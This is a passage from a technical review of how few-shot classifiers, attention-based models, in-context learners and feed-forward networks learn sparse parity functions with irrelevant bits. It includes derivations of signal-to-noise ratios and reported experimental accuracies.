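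At ten bits, the length of the embedding can't fully explain the 62% accuracy, because 100 numbers are more than enough to hold the products of all 45 pairs. The small support set accounts for part of the shortfall. If the embedding contained exactly those 45 products, the classifier would be nearly the same as the kernel that counts matching pairs, and with 20 examples, chance fluctuations in the 44 wrong pairs would limit its accuracy to about 75%. The corresponding figure for five bits is 93%, close to the 90% that Day and colleagues measured. With three relevant bits among ten, 100 numbers could hold most of the 120 three-bit products, but accuracy stayed at chance. The network probably never learned those products, since learning a product of three bits by gradient descent is itself a hard parity problem.

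A separate experiment directly tested whether the networks learn one combination at a time. The first five bits of each string form ten pairs. Day and colleagues used five of the pairs in training and the other five only in testing. Each bit appeared in two training pairs and two test pairs, so only the pairings were new at test time. The strings also had up to two other bits, which were never relevant.

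Accuracy on the new pairs was between 48.7% and 51.1% for embeddings of 1, 10 or 20 numbers, and at most 52.6% for 100 numbers. This is the expected result if the embeddings contain pseudo-features. Different parities are uncorrelated, so an embedding that contains x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ doesn't help with x₂x₃. Day and colleagues attribute the slight gain at 100 numbers to luck, because a large collection of non-linear features will include a few that happen to help with a new pair.

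### How a weighted vote solves XOR

An attention classifier needs no pseudo-features. With bits written as ±1, the dot product of two strings (the sum of the products of their corresponding bits) is n − 2D, where D is the number of positions in which they differ. If the dot product is used as the similarity, each example's weight is proportional to exp(−2τD), so each additional difference divides the weight by e^(2τ). A Gaussian kernel weights examples in the same way, with τ determining its width.

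For the query string 00100, the correct label is 1. Of the eight examples, those with label 1 are at distances 1, 3, 3 and 4 from the query, and those with label 0 are at distances 2, 2, 2 and 3. At τ = 1, the example at distance 1 has over seven times the weight of one at distance 2, and label 1 gets 71% of the vote.

At τ = 0.1, the weights are almost equal and label 0 wins because its examples are closer on average. The prototype classifier makes the same mistake on this query for the same reason. When τ is small, exp(τ · similarity) is close to 1 + τ · similarity, so the vote depends only on the sum for each class. With equal numbers of examples in both classes, comparing these sums is equivalent to comparing class averages.

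*Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) draws a similar contrast for transformers that receive labelled examples in their input. It proves that attention without a softmax can perform one step of gradient descent on a linear classifier. The resulting prediction uses the examples only through label-weighted sums of the inputs, so it would fail on balanced XOR as class averages do. Attention with a softmax can perform the corresponding step for a Gaussian kernel, and training sets the kernel's width, which plays the role of τ. In the paper's experiments, which did not include parity, softmax attention outperformed linear attention on the harder classification tasks.

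When every pattern appears equally often in the support set, the vote is always right if every bit is relevant, so only irrelevant bits can cause errors. With two relevant bits, the query's own pattern adds weight e^(2τ) to the correct label, and the opposite pattern adds e^(−2τ). The two patterns that differ from the query in one bit each add weight 1 to the wrong label. The correct label therefore leads by e^(2τ) − 2 + e^(−2τ) = (e^τ − e^(−τ))², which is positive for any τ above 0.

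### Signal and noise

Day and colleagues calculate how much the irrelevant bits disturb the vote. The calculation is simplest when each irrelevant bit is a fair coin toss. The derivation can leave out the softmax's division, because dividing all the weights by the same positive total cannot change the winner.

1. Count a vote for the correct label as positive and a vote for the wrong label as negative. An example votes correctly if it differs from the query in an even number of relevant bits.
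2. Each relevant bit therefore multiplies an example's vote by e^τ if it matches the query and by −e^(−τ) if it does not. Adding up one copy of each of the 2^k patterns gives (e^τ − e^(−τ))^k, or (2 sinh τ)^k. The support set contains r copies.
3. Each irrelevant bit multiplies the vote by e^τ or e^(−τ) with equal probability, and the average of the two is cosh τ. The average total, or signal, is μ = r · (2 sinh τ)^k · (cosh τ)^m.
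4. The variance of a product of independent factors is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For the m irrelevant bits this is (cosh 2τ)^m − (cosh τ)^(2m). Squaring also removes the minus signs from the relevant bits, so their factors now add up to (2 cosh 2τ)^k. The variance of the total is σ² = r · (2 cosh 2τ)^k · ((cosh 2τ)^m − (cosh τ)^(2m)).
5. Dividing σ² by μ² and simplifying gives

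(σ/μ)² = (1/r) · (1 + 1/(2 sinh²τ))^k · ((1 + tanh²τ)^m − 1).

The ratio σ/μ is the typical size of the noise divided by the signal, so a smaller ratio means fewer errors. At τ = 1, the value Day and colleagues use, the second factor is about 1.36^k and the third is about 1.58^m − 1. If there are no irrelevant bits, the third factor and the noise are both 0.

Suppose two bits are relevant and each pattern occurs five times, as in the experiments on prototypes. With three irrelevant bits, (σ/μ)² is 0.2 × 1.86 × 2.94, or 1.09. If the total follows a normal distribution, it is positive about 83% of the time. With eight irrelevant bits, (σ/μ)² rises to 14 and the accuracy falls to 61%.

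The normal approximation works well with three irrelevant bits but underestimates the vote's accuracy with eight. With eight, much of the variance comes from rare support strings that match the query almost perfectly, which make σ large without causing many errors. Calculating the accuracy directly from the possible distances gives roughly two-thirds. At ten bits, an untrained vote on the raw bits is therefore slightly more accurate than a Prototypical Network trained on 10,000 tasks with a 100-dimensional embedding, which reached 62%. At five bits, the trained network is more accurate, with 90% compared to the vote's 83%.

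### Two slips in the paper

The paper gives the base raised to the power k in its formula for σ/μ as approximately 3.2. The correct value at τ = 1 is the square root of 1.36, or about 1.17. Leaving out the square root in the formula's numerator produces 3.2. With the correct value, one more relevant bit raises σ/μ by 17% if r stays the same, which requires doubling the support set.

The other slip is in the appendix, where the formula for the mean uses the average squared factor of the irrelevant bits instead of their average factor. With fair bits and τ = 1, this replaces 1.54^m with 3.76^m. The misprinted mean would make σ/μ fall as irrelevant bits are added, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The main text has the correct mean, and neither slip affects its argument.

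### Whether the cost grows exponentially

Day and colleagues conclude that misclassification grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant bits. The formula supports this when τ is fixed. For example, at τ = 1, each added bit multiplies the r needed for a given σ/μ by about 1.58 once m is large.

This happens because a fixed τ makes the vote depend on very close matches. At τ = 1, most of the average total comes from examples that agree with the query on about 88% of the irrelevant bits. A random string agrees on about half, and strings that agree on 88% become exponentially rarer as m grows. Using σ overestimates the number of errors, so the r needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of less than 1.58 per bit, though still exponentially.

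However, τ need not stay fixed, and lowering it as m grows changes the result completely. Day and colleagues do not derive this, but it follows from their formula in four steps.

1. Let τ² = a/m for some constant a. When m is large, τ is small, and both sinh²τ and tanh²τ are close to a/m.
2. The factor for the relevant bits becomes (1 + m/(2a))^k, which is close to (m/(2a))^k.
3. The factor for the irrelevant bits becomes (1 + a/m)^m − 1, which approaches e^a − 1 and so stops growing with m.
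4. Together, (σ/μ)² is close to (1/r) · (m/(2a))^k · (e^a − 1).

To hold σ/μ constant, r must therefore grow in proportion to m^k, which is polynomial in m for any fixed k. The best a minimizes (e^a − 1)/a^k. It is about 1.6 for two relevant bits and 2.8 for three, so the best τ is about 1.26/√m for two bits and 1.68/√m for three.

The next table applies the exact formula to two relevant bits. It gives the r at which the noise equals the signal, where accuracy is 84% under the normal approximation. The middle column is for cosine similarity, which Matching Networks use.

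| Irrelevant bits | r at τ = 1 | r at τ = 1/n (cosine similarity) | r at the best τ | Best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 22 | 5.3 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 70 | 213 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 18 | 7,000 | 1,850 | 136 | 0.30 |
| 38 | 66 million | 15,400 | 581 | 0.21 |

The cosine between two ±1 strings is their dot product divided by n. A softmax over the plain cosine, the simplest version that Vinyals and colleagues describe, therefore has τ = 1/n on raw bits. This τ is below the best value, but the required r is still polynomial, growing roughly as m^(2k−1), or m³ in the table.

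The appendix by Day and colleagues instead concludes that cosine similarity leaves the overall picture unchanged. Their formula divides the similarity of the relevant bits by k but leaves the factor for the irrelevant bits as it was. Cosine similarity over the whole string divides both by n, which removes the exponential growth. They also consider squared distance between strings of zeros and ones, which is equivalent to τ = ½ and does keep the growth exponential, with a base of about 1.21 instead of 1.58.

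Attention is still inefficient despite the polynomial result. With two relevant bits among 40, the best τ requires a support set of about 2,300 strings to reach 84% accuracy, whereas testing all 780 pairs of bits would almost certainly identify the relevant pair from 20 strings. The lower bound for kernel methods would also suggest growth of about m^k, since a vote with a fixed τ is a kernel method that treats all bits alike.

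### What the temperature selects

Rewriting the weights explains why an intermediate τ works best. For a single bit, let s be +1 if the example matches the query and −1 if it does not. Then e^(τs) = cosh τ · (1 + s · tanh τ). Multiplying these factors over all n bits and expanding the product gives one term for each subset of the bits. Apart from the common factor (cosh τ)^n, the term for a subset of size k is (tanh τ)^k if the two strings have the same parity on that subset and −(tanh τ)^k if they do not.

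The vote therefore compares the parities of all 2^n subsets, and τ determines how much subsets of each size count. Since tanh τ is less than 1, small subsets always count for more than large ones. When τ is close to 0, single bits dominate, and the classifier reduces to class averages. When τ is very large, tanh τ is close to 1, so the parity that matters is only one of 2^n parities that count almost equally.

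The best τ gives enough weight to subsets of size k without including too many larger ones. For two relevant bits, the kernel that counts matching pairs gives weight only to subsets of size two. With 40 bits, attention at its best τ needs about three times as many examples as that kernel.

### Why one relevant bit is a mild case

If only one bit is relevant, class averages distinguish the classes. The relevant bit averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and each irrelevant bit averages close to 0 in both. More examples bring the irrelevant averages closer to 0, which is why prototypes are effective on monothetic classes.

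The formula for attention gives the same answer as τ approaches 0. With k = 1, the factor for the relevant bit grows as 1/(2τ²) and the factor for the irrelevant bits shrinks as mτ². The τ² cancels, leaving (σ/μ)² = m/(2r). The support set has N = 2r examples, so this equals m/N, and the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to m. With eight irrelevant bits and a support set of ten, the normal approximation gives an accuracy of 87%.

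With k ≥ 2 relevant bits, the signal shrinks as τ^k but the noise shrinks only as τ. The powers of τ therefore don't fully cancel, and lowering τ too far worsens the signal-to-noise ratio. Choosing τ for parity thus requires a compromise that a one-bit rule does not.

The effect is mild only when τ is small. At τ = 1, the factor 1.58^m − 1 appears even for a one-bit rule, and accuracy in the same example is only about 62%. Day and colleagues make the same point with a vote that misclassifies a zebra as a big cat because one of the labelled examples is a striped tiger.

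Even growth in proportion to n is much faster than the log n growth in the number of examples needed to check each bit separately. *Approximate is Good Enough* proves that, for one-bit rules, the number of examples kernel methods need grows at least in proportion to n, and this result does hold for classification error.

### Large τ and the nearest neighbour

As τ increases, the closest support string dominates the vote. A string one bit further away has e^(−2τ) times its weight. Once τ exceeds ½ ln(N − 1), a single nearest example outweighs all the others combined. For a support set of 20, that happens at about τ = 1.5, so τ = 1 is already fairly close to nearest-neighbour classification. If several strings are equally close, a vote among them decides the label.

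In this limit, the formula for (σ/μ)² approaches (2^m − 1)/r. The expected number of support strings that match the query on every bit is r/2^m, so the formula in effect describes a classifier that relies on exact copies. Nearest neighbour does better because it uses the closest string when there is no exact copy. With eight irrelevant bits and r = 5, the formula and the normal approximation predict an accuracy of 56% for nearest neighbour, while the earlier calculation from distances gives about 64% for 20 random examples. The ratio therefore predicts accuracy reliably when τ is small and many examples contribute, but poorly when τ is large.

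This also means that tuning τ improves accuracy on short strings less than the table of required r suggests. With eight irrelevant bits and 20 examples, nearest neighbour, τ = 1 and the best τ all give accuracies between 64% and about 68%. The choice of τ matters much more with long strings and large support sets, where a low τ can combine weak evidence from many examples.

### Choosing τ in practice

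Training can adjust τ indirectly, through the embedding. If an embedding multiplies every bit by a constant c, every dot product is multiplied by c², which has the same effect as multiplying τ by c². A network that uses dot-product attention and is trained on many tasks of the same length could therefore find a suitable τ, but it could not learn in advance which bits to favour.

Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) also found that τ needs adjusting when classifying tabular data. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, they used a language model to embed each row of a table and classified new rows by a softmax-weighted vote over up to a few dozen labelled rows. The best τ varied considerably with the data set and the number of examples, so they trained a small predictor to choose it for each task. They compared this predictor with a rule that sets τ to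 the inverse of the angle between the query and its closest example.

On parity, the best τ depends on both k and m, so a support set drawn from a different kind of task may need a different value. But τ scales every bit's contribution equally, so it cannot make the relevant bits count for more than the others. Day and colleagues therefore add a step before the vote that uses each task's support set to score the bits.

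## Picking out the relevant bits afresh from each task's examples

The scoring step that Day and colleagues add before the vote has no trained weights of its own. The examples in each class attend to one another several times, and a bit scores highly if its values still differ between examples afterwards. The weighted vote then uses the scores to shrink the irrelevant bits so they add less noise.

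### How self-attention scores each bit

The procedure has five steps.

1. Standardise each feature over the whole support set by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation plus a small constant. A feature with the same value in every example becomes 0 and cannot dominate the comparisons.
2. Within each class, replace every example with a weighted average of all the examples in that class, including itself. The weights are a softmax over τ times the dot products between examples.
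3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Score each feature by how much it still varies over the support set, for instance by its mean absolute deviation.
5. Return to the original examples, multiply every feature of the support set and the query by its score, and take the weighted vote.

The labels affect the scores only by determining which examples step 2 averages together.

### Why relevant bits survive the averaging

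With two relevant bits, one class contains the patterns (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so any two of its examples agree on both relevant bits or on neither. The dot product is 4 higher when they agree on both than when they agree on neither, which multiplies the weight by e^(4τ), or about 55 at τ = 1. An irrelevant bit agrees or disagrees independently of the others, and agreement multiplies the weight by only e^(2τ), or about 7.

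Each example's average therefore comes mostly from examples with the same values in the relevant bits, so those bits hardly change. The irrelevant bits vary across those examples, so they partly cancel in the average.

The calculation is exact if the support set contains every string equally often. Let a be the size of the relevant bits and b the size of the irrelevant ones. These sizes are also the scores, and both start at 1. Each round replaces a with a · tanh(2τa²) and b with b · tanh(τb²), regardless of how many irrelevant bits there are.

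| Rounds | Relevant, τ = 1 | Irrelevant, τ = 1 | Relevant, τ = 2 | Irrelevant, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The irrelevant bits shrink faster each round because a smaller bit has less influence on the next round's weights. Three rounds at τ = 1 are enough to separate the two kinds of bit. Step 5 rescales both the query and the examples, so a bit's effect on their dot product depends on the square of its score. A relevant bit then counts almost 190 times as much as an irrelevant one.

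Too many rounds destroy the relevant bits as well. Softmax weights are never zero, so repeated averaging eventually draws all the examples of a class to a single point. A larger τ delays this, but it also delays the loss of the irrelevant bits, so the right number of rounds depends on τ.

With more relevant bits, the advantage is smaller. If t = tanh τ, the first round multiplies an irrelevant bit by t and a relevant one by

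(t + t^(k−1)) / (1 + t^k).

At τ = 1, this is 0.96 for two relevant bits, 0.93 for three and 0.90 for four, compared with 0.76 for an irrelevant bit. At τ = 0.3, the figures are 0.54, 0.37 and 0.31, compared with 0.29. The term t^(k−1) distinguishes the relevant bits, and it shrinks as k grows, as a relevant bit's score does in Relief.

### What goes wrong with few examples

A real support set contains only some of the strings, and chance patterns among them can affect the scores, as the table of eight five-bit examples from the beginning shows. Every column in it has four zeros and four ones, so standardising turns each zero into −1 and each one into +1. One round at τ = ½ gives the following scores.

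| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after one round | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The relevant bits, 3 and 5, score higher than bits 2 and 4, but the irrelevant bit 1 scores highest. Three of the four examples in each class happen to share a value of bit 1, and averaging within a class preserves whatever most of its members share. This is useful when one feature defines the class, but here the shared value is a coincidence, which also causes errors in a prototype classifier. Relief compares examples with opposite labels as well as examples within a class, and it ranked bits 3 and 5 first on this table.

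In small classes, an irrelevant bit often has the same value in most of the examples by chance. With two relevant bits and five copies of each pattern, a class has ten examples, and an irrelevant bit splits them 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. In a class of 40, a split of 28 to 12 or more uneven occurs about 2% of the time.

Another problem is that long strings allow very little averaging, so all the scores stay close to 1. With eight irrelevant bits and τ = 1, the four other examples that share an example's relevant pattern together get, on average, only about 4% as much weight as the example itself. Lowering τ increases the averaging but makes the scores depend more on accidental imbalances.

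### Accuracy on strings of five and ten bits

Day and colleagues combined the scoring step with a Matching Network whose embedding had n numbers and tested it on the same parity tasks as their Prototypical Networks. The table also gives the probability that a query has an exact copy in the support set.

| n | k | m | Support examples | Queries with an exact copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
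| 5 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 49% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 76% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80 | 97% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 2% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 40 | 4% | 82.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 80 | 8% | 96.3% |

At ten bits, accuracy rises with the number of relevant bits, k, but results for different k are not comparable. The support set has N = 5 · 2^k examples, so it is four times as large for k = 4 as for k = 2, and there are six irrelevant bits instead of eight. The higher accuracy at k = 4 therefore does not show that a parity of four bits is easier to find than a parity of two.

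Comparing the two string lengths at the same k is fairer because the support set stays the same size. With two relevant bits, increasing the number of irrelevant bits from three to eight reduces accuracy from 99.6% to 75.9%. With four relevant bits, increasing it from one to six reduces accuracy from 100% to 96.3%.

The 75.9% is well above the best Prototypical Network's 62% and above the roughly two-thirds expected from an untrained vote on the raw bits. It roughly matches the 75% expected from the kernel that counts matching pairs, but is far below what testing every pair would achieve.

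These results do not separate the effect of the scoring step from that of the Matching Network, because the comparison did not include a Matching Network without the scoring step. In a further experiment, Day and colleagues separated the two by running the weighted vote with and without the scores on parities of four bits, varying r and m. With two copies of each pattern and three irrelevant bits (32 examples of seven-bit strings), the scores raised accuracy by 38 percentage points, so the vote without them was at most 62% accurate.

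Neither version worked when there were many irrelevant bits and few copies of each pattern. The scores depend on finding similar examples within a class, so they become unreliable under the same conditions as the vote does.

A variant keeps the k highest-scoring bits unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It did considerably better when there were many irrelevant bits, because the small weights that the ordinary version leaves on them add up over a long string. Unlike the ordinary version, though, it requires knowing k.

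### Digits, alphabets and photographs

In the next experiments, the classifier had to extract the features from images. Day and colleagues built tasks from pictures that each contained four handwritten MNIST digits. In one task, class 0 contained pictures with either a 1 at the bottom left and a red digit at the bottom right, or a 6 and a green digit in those positions. Class 1 had the other two combinations, so the label was the XOR of a shape and a colour. Each support set had 96 pictures, 24 for each combination.

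The "clean" version had no irrelevant digits, the "colourless" version had irrelevant digits but no colours, and the "full" version had both. All the networks trained only on tasks that a single feature could solve. The table shows their accuracy on XOR tasks, with their accuracy on single-feature tasks in brackets.

| Classifier | Clean | Colourless | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network | 50.6% (97.9%) | 49.9% (92.8%) | 49.8% (94.5%) |
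| Matching Network | 57.6% (79.6%) | 61.0% (69.7%) | 56.6% (70.1%) |
| Matching Network with scores | 98.3% (96.8%) | 98.0% (94.5%) | 60.4% (75.0%) |

With the scores, the attention classifier was almost perfect at XOR on the first two versions, although it had seen no XOR task in training. On the full version, the scores added less than four points, even though the classifier was trained on 100,000 tasks instead of 10,000. With the scores, it was also almost 20 points behind the Prototypical Network on single-feature tasks.

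The embedding is probably responsible for much of this. In a separate experiment, Day and colleagues first trained a network to name all four digits and their colours, then gave its outputs to an attention classifier, which reached 93.4% on XOR tasks. The scoring step can only weight the features that the embedding supplies, so it helps little if those features mix digit and colour.

Gains on less artificial images varied. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the scores raised a Matching Network's accuracy from 78.4% to 94.2% in distinguishing three alphabets. With a pre-trained embedding, plain nearest neighbour already reached 95.7%, and the scores added only 0.3 points. On groups of photograph categories from TieredImageNet, the gain over a Matching Network was about one point or less. These classes contain several distinct kinds of member, but the kinds need not combine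 like an XOR.

### Learning a procedure from many tasks

Day and colleagues designed their selection procedure by hand, but a sequence model could learn one instead. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set out a standard way to test this. In in-context learning, a model receives the support set and the query as a single input, called a prompt, and predicts the query's label without changing its weights. As with Matching Networks, every training prompt is a new task. The paper found that transformers could learn linear functions this way about as well as least squares, the best method for that task.

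*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to Boolean functions, including sparse parity. Each prompt had 140 strings. The results below are for the last string, which the model had to label using the other 139 as examples.

| Method | n = 10, k = 2 | n = 20, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.7% | 49.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.7% | 55.3% |
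| Feed-forward network trained on that prompt's examples | 100.0% | 50.2% |

The transformers had up to 16 layers and trained for up to 500,000 steps on prompts with far more examples than needed to identify the relevant bits. Four other architectures also stayed near chance on both tasks. The same transformers reached 100% on conjunctions of up to 28 bits and 91.5% on majority.

When Bhattamishra and colleagues labelled the strings by the nearest-neighbour rule itself, a transformer learned to reproduce the rule with 100% accuracy. This makes the failure on ten bits more puzzling, because the rule would have given about 82% accuracy on parity, yet the transformer trained on parity did not learn it. The gradients in parity training fell almost to zero after a few iterations, which did not happen with conjunctions. Bhattamishra and colleagues left the cause open. They noted that Gaussian elimination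 proceeds in sequence whereas a transformer processes its input in parallel, but this would not explain the failure on two relevant bits, for which a model could test all 45 pairs in parallel.

Transformers classified later strings perfectly when each prompt began with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that identifies the function. For sparse parity, the sequence has one string for each of the k relevant bits, with a 1 at that bit and zeros elsewhere. In the five-bit task, where the third and fifth bits are relevant, the strings would be 00100 and 00001. A transformer can therefore compute the parity of whichever bits are marked in the prompt. With random examples, it must also work out which bits are relevant.

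### Mamba and hybrid models

The difficulty depended on the architecture. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with ten bits, two of them relevant, and 140 examples. Transformers stayed at chance with up to 24 layers and a million training steps. Mamba, which reads its input in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, solved the task with two layers.

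A transformer with a single Mamba block at the start learned the task almost as efficiently. A hybrid with Mamba blocks only in later layers also succeeded, but needed much more training. Park and colleagues suggest that sequential processing helps, and that the convolution at the start of a Mamba block, which mixes neighbouring items, may be crucial. Each string is next to its label in these prompts, so the convolution would combine them early. But neither property is enough by itself, since LSTMs, which process their input sequentially, and Hyena, which uses convolutions, both failed in the earlier experiments.

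Mamba's success is also limited evidence that it can pick out the relevant bits afresh, because ten bits form only 45 pairs. Training used about 32 million prompts, so each pair came up roughly 700,000 times, and the test prompts used the same pairs. Mamba could have learned 45 separate products and a way to choose between them, which would not help with a pair that was not in its training data.

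### Unseen subsets and intermediate answers

In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on some subsets and tested them on others. With ten bits, two of them relevant, transformers given ordinary prompts again scored only slightly above chance, no matter how many subsets they had trained on.

In the next experiment, each example gave the running parity after each relevant bit instead of just the final label. In the five-bit task, where bits 3 and 5 are relevant, the string 00111 has a 1 in both, so its running parity is 1 and then 0. The transformer had to produce the same kind of sequence for the query.

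With this format, a transformer trained on about 122 subsets of 15 bits labelled strings for unseen subsets with over 95% accuracy. Accuracy was similar for every subset size k from 3 to 7, although the number of possible subsets rises from 455 to 6,435. Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to read the hidden positions from the transformer's internal activity, one position at each step. These classifiers were right 91% to 100% of the time, which suggests that the transformer identified the relevant bits.

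However, the intermediate answers make the problem much easier. The first answer is the value of one relevant bit, so checking each bit separately finds it. The change from each answer to the next gives the value of another relevant bit, which can be found the same way. A search among 6,435 subsets becomes seven searches among 15 bits. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a selection procedure that works on new subsets, but only with hints that ordinary sparse parity does not provide.

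The choice of training subsets also mattered. In tests with three relevant bits among ten, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every subset containing both bits 4 and 6 from training. The transformer still reached 96.2% accuracy on those subsets, whereas Prototypical Networks stayed near chance on unseen pairs. When they instead removed every subset whose second relevant position was 5, the transformer's accuracy on the missing subsets was 45.6%. It had seen bit 5 in other places in the order, but did not transfer what it had learned.

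### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model applies in-context learning to tables of data. TabPFN, the best-known example, is a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial data sets generated from random networks of cause and effect. A user supplies labelled and unlabelled rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training.

McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, tested TabPFN-v2 on the parity of all the columns in tables with three to ten columns. With ten columns and 127 training rows, about 12% of the 1,024 possible rows, its accuracy was over 99%. A Gaussian kernel machine would need at least 512 rows to compute this parity perfectly, so TabPFN-v2 does much more than compare whole rows using a fixed similarity measure. With 127 training rows in each case, its accuracy rose from seven columns to nine and began to fall at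 ten.

This test has no irrelevant columns, so TabPFN-v2 did not have to select the relevant ones. It could label every row once it had inferred that the label was the parity of all the columns. If only two of ten columns were relevant, it would have to choose among 45 possible parities.

Other researchers have tested TabPFN with uninformative columns on ordinary prediction problems rather than parity. The original paper, *TabPFN* (2022), added shuffled copies of existing columns to real data sets. These reduced TabPFN's accuracy more than that of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and the paper suggested including more uninformative columns in TabPFN's artificial training data.

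In more recent studies, irrelevant features did less harm. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) added irrelevant and correlated columns to synthetic data and found that performance stayed high. TabPFN's attention concentrated more on the informative columns with each layer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), padding 49 data sets with noise lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.845. The average score of XGBoost, a tree-based method, fell from 0.828 to 0.821.

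Good results on the noise tests are weak evidence about sparse parity. XGBoost lost little performance on them, but its greedy trees would not cope with useless columns if the label were an XOR. TabPFN might likewise be checking each column against the label separately. McCarter's test required TabPFN to handle an interaction and the noise tests required it to ignore columns, but a hidden parity requires it to do both at once.

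### Language models

Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave parity problems to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B, the leading language models of 2023. They prompted the models with labelled strings of 5, 7 or 15 bits and had them predict the label of one more string. The models did better than chance and about as well as a nearest-neighbour classifier.

The parity in these problems could involve any subset of the bits, on average half of them, so the problems were not sparse. The shortest strings were also a weak test because there are only 32 strings of five bits, so in a prompt with 49 examples, the query has already appeared among them about 80% of the time. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. A current model that can write and run code could solve the same problem by Gaussian elimination, but that would test its programming rather than its ability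 to infer the relevant bits directly from the examples.

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model proposes many short programs that might explain the labelled examples. The method then runs each program on held-out examples and keeps the most accurate one. On variants of parity, it often recovered the exact rule from a small labelled set, and the chosen program also worked on strings much longer than those in the examples.

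The method resembles testing every subset, except that the language model selects the candidates to test. In the same experiments, in-context learning, fine-tuned language models and transformers trained from scratch could fit the examples but did not generalise reliably.

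## Feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent

When the relevant bits stay the same for every example, feed-forward networks can learn sparse parity by gradient descent, usually after a long period in which their accuracy stays at chance. Irrelevant bits make the relevant ones harder to find, although the parity itself is no harder for a network to compute.

### A few hidden neurons are enough

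A feed-forward network with one hidden layer passes its input to a row of hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies every bit by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network then adds a weighted sum of the neurons' results to another constant, and the sign of that sum gives the predicted label.

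In the five-bit task, where bits 3 and 5 are relevant, two hidden neurons can compute the label exactly. In the ±1 coding,

x₃x₅ = ReLU(x₃ + x₅) + ReLU(−x₃ − x₅) − 1.

If the two bits agree, one neuron gives 2 and the output is 1. If they differ, both neurons give 0 and the output is −1. For three relevant bits with sum s, three neurons are enough:

ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) − 1.

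In general, a network needs k ReLU neurons to compute the parity of k bits, which Barak and colleagues give as the minimum. That number does not depend on the length of the string, because every neuron can have a weight of 0 for each irrelevant bit. The difficulty is therefore in finding the right weights.

Gradient descent starts from random weights and updates them in steps. Each step measures the loss, a penalty for wrong or weak predictions, on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

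### The limit on learning from averages

Each entry in the gradient is an average over the batch. A statistical-query learner uses only averages of this kind, each with a small error, and needs many of them to find a hidden parity.

1. With squared error and similar losses, the labels affect a weight's gradient only through the average of y · g(x), where y is the label and g(x) is how fast the network's output changes with that weight. This average is the correlation between the label and g.
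2. If g always lies between −1 and 1, the average of its square is at most 1.
3. The C(n, k) candidate parities are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular directions. The squares of g's correlations with all of them therefore add up to at most 1.
4. It follows that at most 1/ε² candidates have a correlation of ε or more with g. If the measured average can be wrong by ε, a result of 0 is consistent with all the other candidates.

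With an error of 0.1, one average can rule out at most 100 candidates. Three relevant bits among 40 give 9,880 candidates, so the learner needs at least 99 averages. With 80 bits, there are 82,160 candidates and the learner needs at least 822 averages. Doubling the length of the string therefore multiplies this minimum by about eight. For k relevant bits among n, it grows roughly as n^k.

A learner can make each average more informative by using more examples, since an error of ε requires about 1/ε² of them. Edelman, Goel and colleagues, in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, combine these quantities in a single condition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network that succeeds with probability p on every possible subset must satisfy

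weights × steps × examples ≥ ½ · p · C(n, k).

The proof allows for worst-case errors in the gradient, but ordinary sampling errors may not be that bad. The condition is easy to meet on short strings. For three relevant bits among 40, the right-hand side is below 5,000, and a network with ten hidden neurons has over 400 weights, so a single step on a dozen examples would satisfy it. The bound is mainly useful for showing how fast the required resources must grow. It does not apply to Gaussian elimination, because that method combines individual examples.

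### The signal in the first gradient

To explain how gradient descent finds the relevant bits, Barak and colleagues consider a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. The neuron has a nonzero output only for strings with more +1s than −1s. If the loss is minus the label y times the output, the gradient for the weight on bit i is minus the average of y · x_i over all strings, with the product replaced by 0 for strings where the neuron outputs 0.

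If bit i is relevant, multiplying the label by x_i cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, multiplying adds it, giving a parity of k + 1 bits. The smaller parity is more strongly correlated with whether a string has more +1s than −1s, so the gradient is larger for relevant bits. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. In the five-bit task, the gradient has size 3/16 for bits 3 and 5 and 1/16 for the others.

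Both values shrink as strings get longer. The next table applies the formula to 41-bit strings. Its last column gives the number of examples at which chance error in the gradient is as large as the signal.

| Relevant bits | Gradient for a relevant bit | Gradient for an irrelevant bit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.0016 | about 130 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00013 | about 190,000 |

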